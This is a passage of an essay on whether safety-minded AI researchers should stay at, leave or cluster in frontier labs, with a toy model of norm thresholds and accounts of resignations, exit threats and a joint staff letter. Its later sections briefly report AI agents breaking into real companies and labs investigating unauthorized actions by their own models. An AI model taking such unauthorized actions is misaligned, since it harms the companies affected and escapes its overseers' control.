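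Safety researchers can speed up the race too. Some of their best work, such as training from human feedback, makes models easier to ship, so Bengio's complaint applies to it. A lab with no safety researchers might have to launch more slowly, or it might launch just as fast with worse models. No lab has tried this, so it is hard to know which would happen.

The effect of leaving also depends on who takes over the job. Suppose a pretraining researcher resigns and an equally good one starts the next week. The race has hardly slowed, and the lab has lost someone who might have objected to a reckless decision. If the lab can't find a good replacement, the resignation sets it back. Benton says many safety researchers fear that less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. Bengio says the companies make a similar argument, each claiming that it must develop the technology first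 because the others wouldn't use it morally. He rejects this argument because he thinks no company is ready to build such systems safely, so being better than the others isn't enough.

Carlsmith also replies that a particular person might do good at a lab even if the lab does more harm than good. He gives the example of Hubinger, whose work at Anthropic he thinks is worthwhile. But he accepts that an employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who wants to be an exception therefore needs a specific reason, such as a role with unusual influence.

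The case for staying also weakens as jobs outside the labs improve. Carlsmith wrote that if he ever left Anthropic, it would most likely be to do more valuable work elsewhere. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He also says LawZero needs more people, so his appeal to lab staff is partly a recruitment pitch, but it still answers those who say they have nowhere else to go.

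### Gathering careful people in one lab

Some people who accept the case for working at a lab think safety-minded staff should gather at the most careful one. There they would have like-minded colleagues, wouldn't have to argue for basic precautions every week, and could give one company enough careful people to withstand commercial pressure. Most people who hold this view consider Anthropic the most careful lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits it with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture".

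Carlsmith sees some of these benefits but worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. People who all work in one place may start to think alike and hesitate to criticize their employer, and if the company goes wrong, so does much of the field. IT之家 notes that Zarkesh used to describe Anthropic's culture as a hive mind. Despite his concerns, Carlsmith joined the company because he thought this particular job was better done there.

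An invented example shows when gathering safety staff at one lab helps. Labs A and B each have 40 safety staff. The norm against launching a model before its tests are finished holds at a lab only if at least 30 of its safety staff would enforce it. Everyone who moves from A to B supports the norm, and Lab A doesn't replace them.

| Supporters at the start | After 10 people move from A to B | After 15 people move from A to B |
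|---|---|---|
| A 40, B 40 | A 30, B 50: both keep the norm | A 25, B 55: A loses it |
| A 40, B 20 | A 30, B 30: A keeps it and B gains it | A 25, B 35: A loses it and B gains it |
| A 40, B 10 | A 30, B 20: nothing changes | A 25, B 25: A loses it and B doesn't gain it |
| A 20, B 20 | A 10, B 30: B gains it | A 5, B 35: B gains it |

If both labs start with 40 supporters, ten moves from Lab A to Lab B change nothing, and 15 end the norm at Lab A without helping Lab B. If Lab B starts with 20, ten moves are ideal because both labs end up with the norm, but another five would end it at Lab A. If Lab B starts with only ten, 15 moves leave neither lab with the norm, although the total number of supporters hasn't changed.

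The argument for gathering safety-minded staff at one lab is strongest when supporters of the norm are scarce. With 20 supporters at each of two labs, neither has the norm, and moving ten from one to the other creates it there. With 40 at each, both labs already have the norm, so moving people can't create it and could end it at the lab they leave. People who disagree about whether to join Anthropic may have different estimates of how many researchers would insist on finishing the tests.

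Individuals can't easily tell what their own move would do. When Lab A starts with 40 supporters, the first ten departures are harmless and the 11th ends the norm, but the 11th person can't know that. Someone who leaves for METR affects Lab A as much as someone who leaves for Lab B, but no other lab gains a supporter, so the work at METR has to make up for any loss.

The results also change if a norm depends on the share of staff who support it rather than the number. Suppose it needs support from three quarters of a lab's safety staff. If ten supporters joined Lab B, where 20 of the 40 safety staff already support the norm, support would rise to 30 out of 50, or only 60%. Lab B would need all 40 of Lab A's staff to reach 75%: (20 + 40) / (40 + 40). Under this rule, a few recruits are very unlikely to change an established lab, which is consistent with how little change anyone can attribute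 to the people who moved between OpenAI and Anthropic one at a time.

If Coxon's comparison is right, Anthropic already has plenty of people who take the danger seriously and OpenAI has too few. The more common move, from OpenAI to Anthropic, would then be less useful than a move to OpenAI like Dylan Scandinaro's. But OpenAI adopted its strictest precautions in 2026, after years of losing such people. Accidents and laws can evidently make up for a shortage of such staff, and one executive who controls launch dates may have more influence than 30 researchers.

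### The threat to leave

Researchers can also influence a lab by being ready to leave it. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organization's decline by leaving or by complaining. Managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most go first, and nobody remains to complain.

Top AI researchers are in a strong position to make this threat because they are hard to replace. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. People who make models stronger probably have more of this leverage than safety staff, whose departure delays fewer products. A pretraining researcher like Coxon may therefore have the most bargaining power, despite having the weakest case for staying on other grounds.

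The clearest use of the threat to leave had little to do with caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying it could no longer trust him to be candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Staff can therefore force a lab to change course, but the direction depends on what most of them want. In this case, they overruled the body responsible for holding the chief executive to OpenAI's mission.

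Curi describes several more recent cases where researchers seem to have pushed toward caution. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favors the AI industry after some researchers openly criticized the group. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. At Anthropic, researchers complicated its attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

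The canceled donation is the best evidence of the three, because researchers had objected to that specific group. The change on regulation has more alternative explanations. An OpenAI spokesperson said that internal debate was good, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drove its positions. Curi's sources also say that executives were adapting to a public backlash against AI, and that once some regulation looked inevitable, companies preferred to shape it.

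Even some critics believe the researchers had influence. A person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The critic had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI fired three of its safety staff that October, so scarcity doesn't protect everyone.

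A threat to leave works only while the person is still there, and only if managers believe it. People who resign give up their own leverage but may increase their former colleagues' leverage, because each resignation makes the next threat more credible. Coxon's post announcing his departure got more than 115 million views within days, which would have given any executive who saw the reaction a better idea of how much another public resignation might hurt the company.

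### Joint letters and a shared professional norm

Staff at different labs have also acted together. In July 2026 they published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for tools that would let people slow automated AI development. By September more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan.

The letter shows that many people at competing companies share an opinion, but not that they hold each other to a standard of conduct, as a professional norm would require. The signers didn't promise to refuse any work, so they could continue training stronger models without breaking their word. Signing also carried little risk at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei had signed too.

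The events of the following weeks are somewhat better evidence. Benton, Engels and Coxon left two companies for very similar reasons, and Hubinger and Marks publicly supported Coxon while still working for the company he had criticized. Evidently none of them put loyalty to their employer first. However, all five had just watched AI agents break into real companies, which could have led them to the same conclusion even if they shared no norms.

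Bengio's appeal shows that AI researchers are far from agreeing on their professional obligations. He wants people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs, but he writes that he doesn't judge those who stay. If researchers had a firm norm against working at these labs, Hubinger would have lost his peers' respect by remaining at Anthropic, and Carlsmith by joining it. Instead, people on both sides still cite each other with approval. Researchers do seem to share a weaker expectation that they should be honest in public about how dangerous they think the technology is.

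There are some signs that the companies responded. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly because of this growing concern. But both were also investigating unauthorized actions by their models, which is reason enough to pause. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, a month after the letter.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own staff. By early December, the company had also decided to delay its next big pretraining run and move a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh calls these meaningful sacrifices and gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for them. He and Coxon had doubted that a lab would make such sacrifices while trying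 to stay ahead.

It is unclear how much of this the staff caused. Amodei had signed the July letter before Coxon resigned, and he may have been planning the essay for some time. The summer's incidents and the prospect of regulation pushed in the same direction. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic's managers were planning in August, before the resignations, and whether any of them changed their minds for fear of losing more staff.
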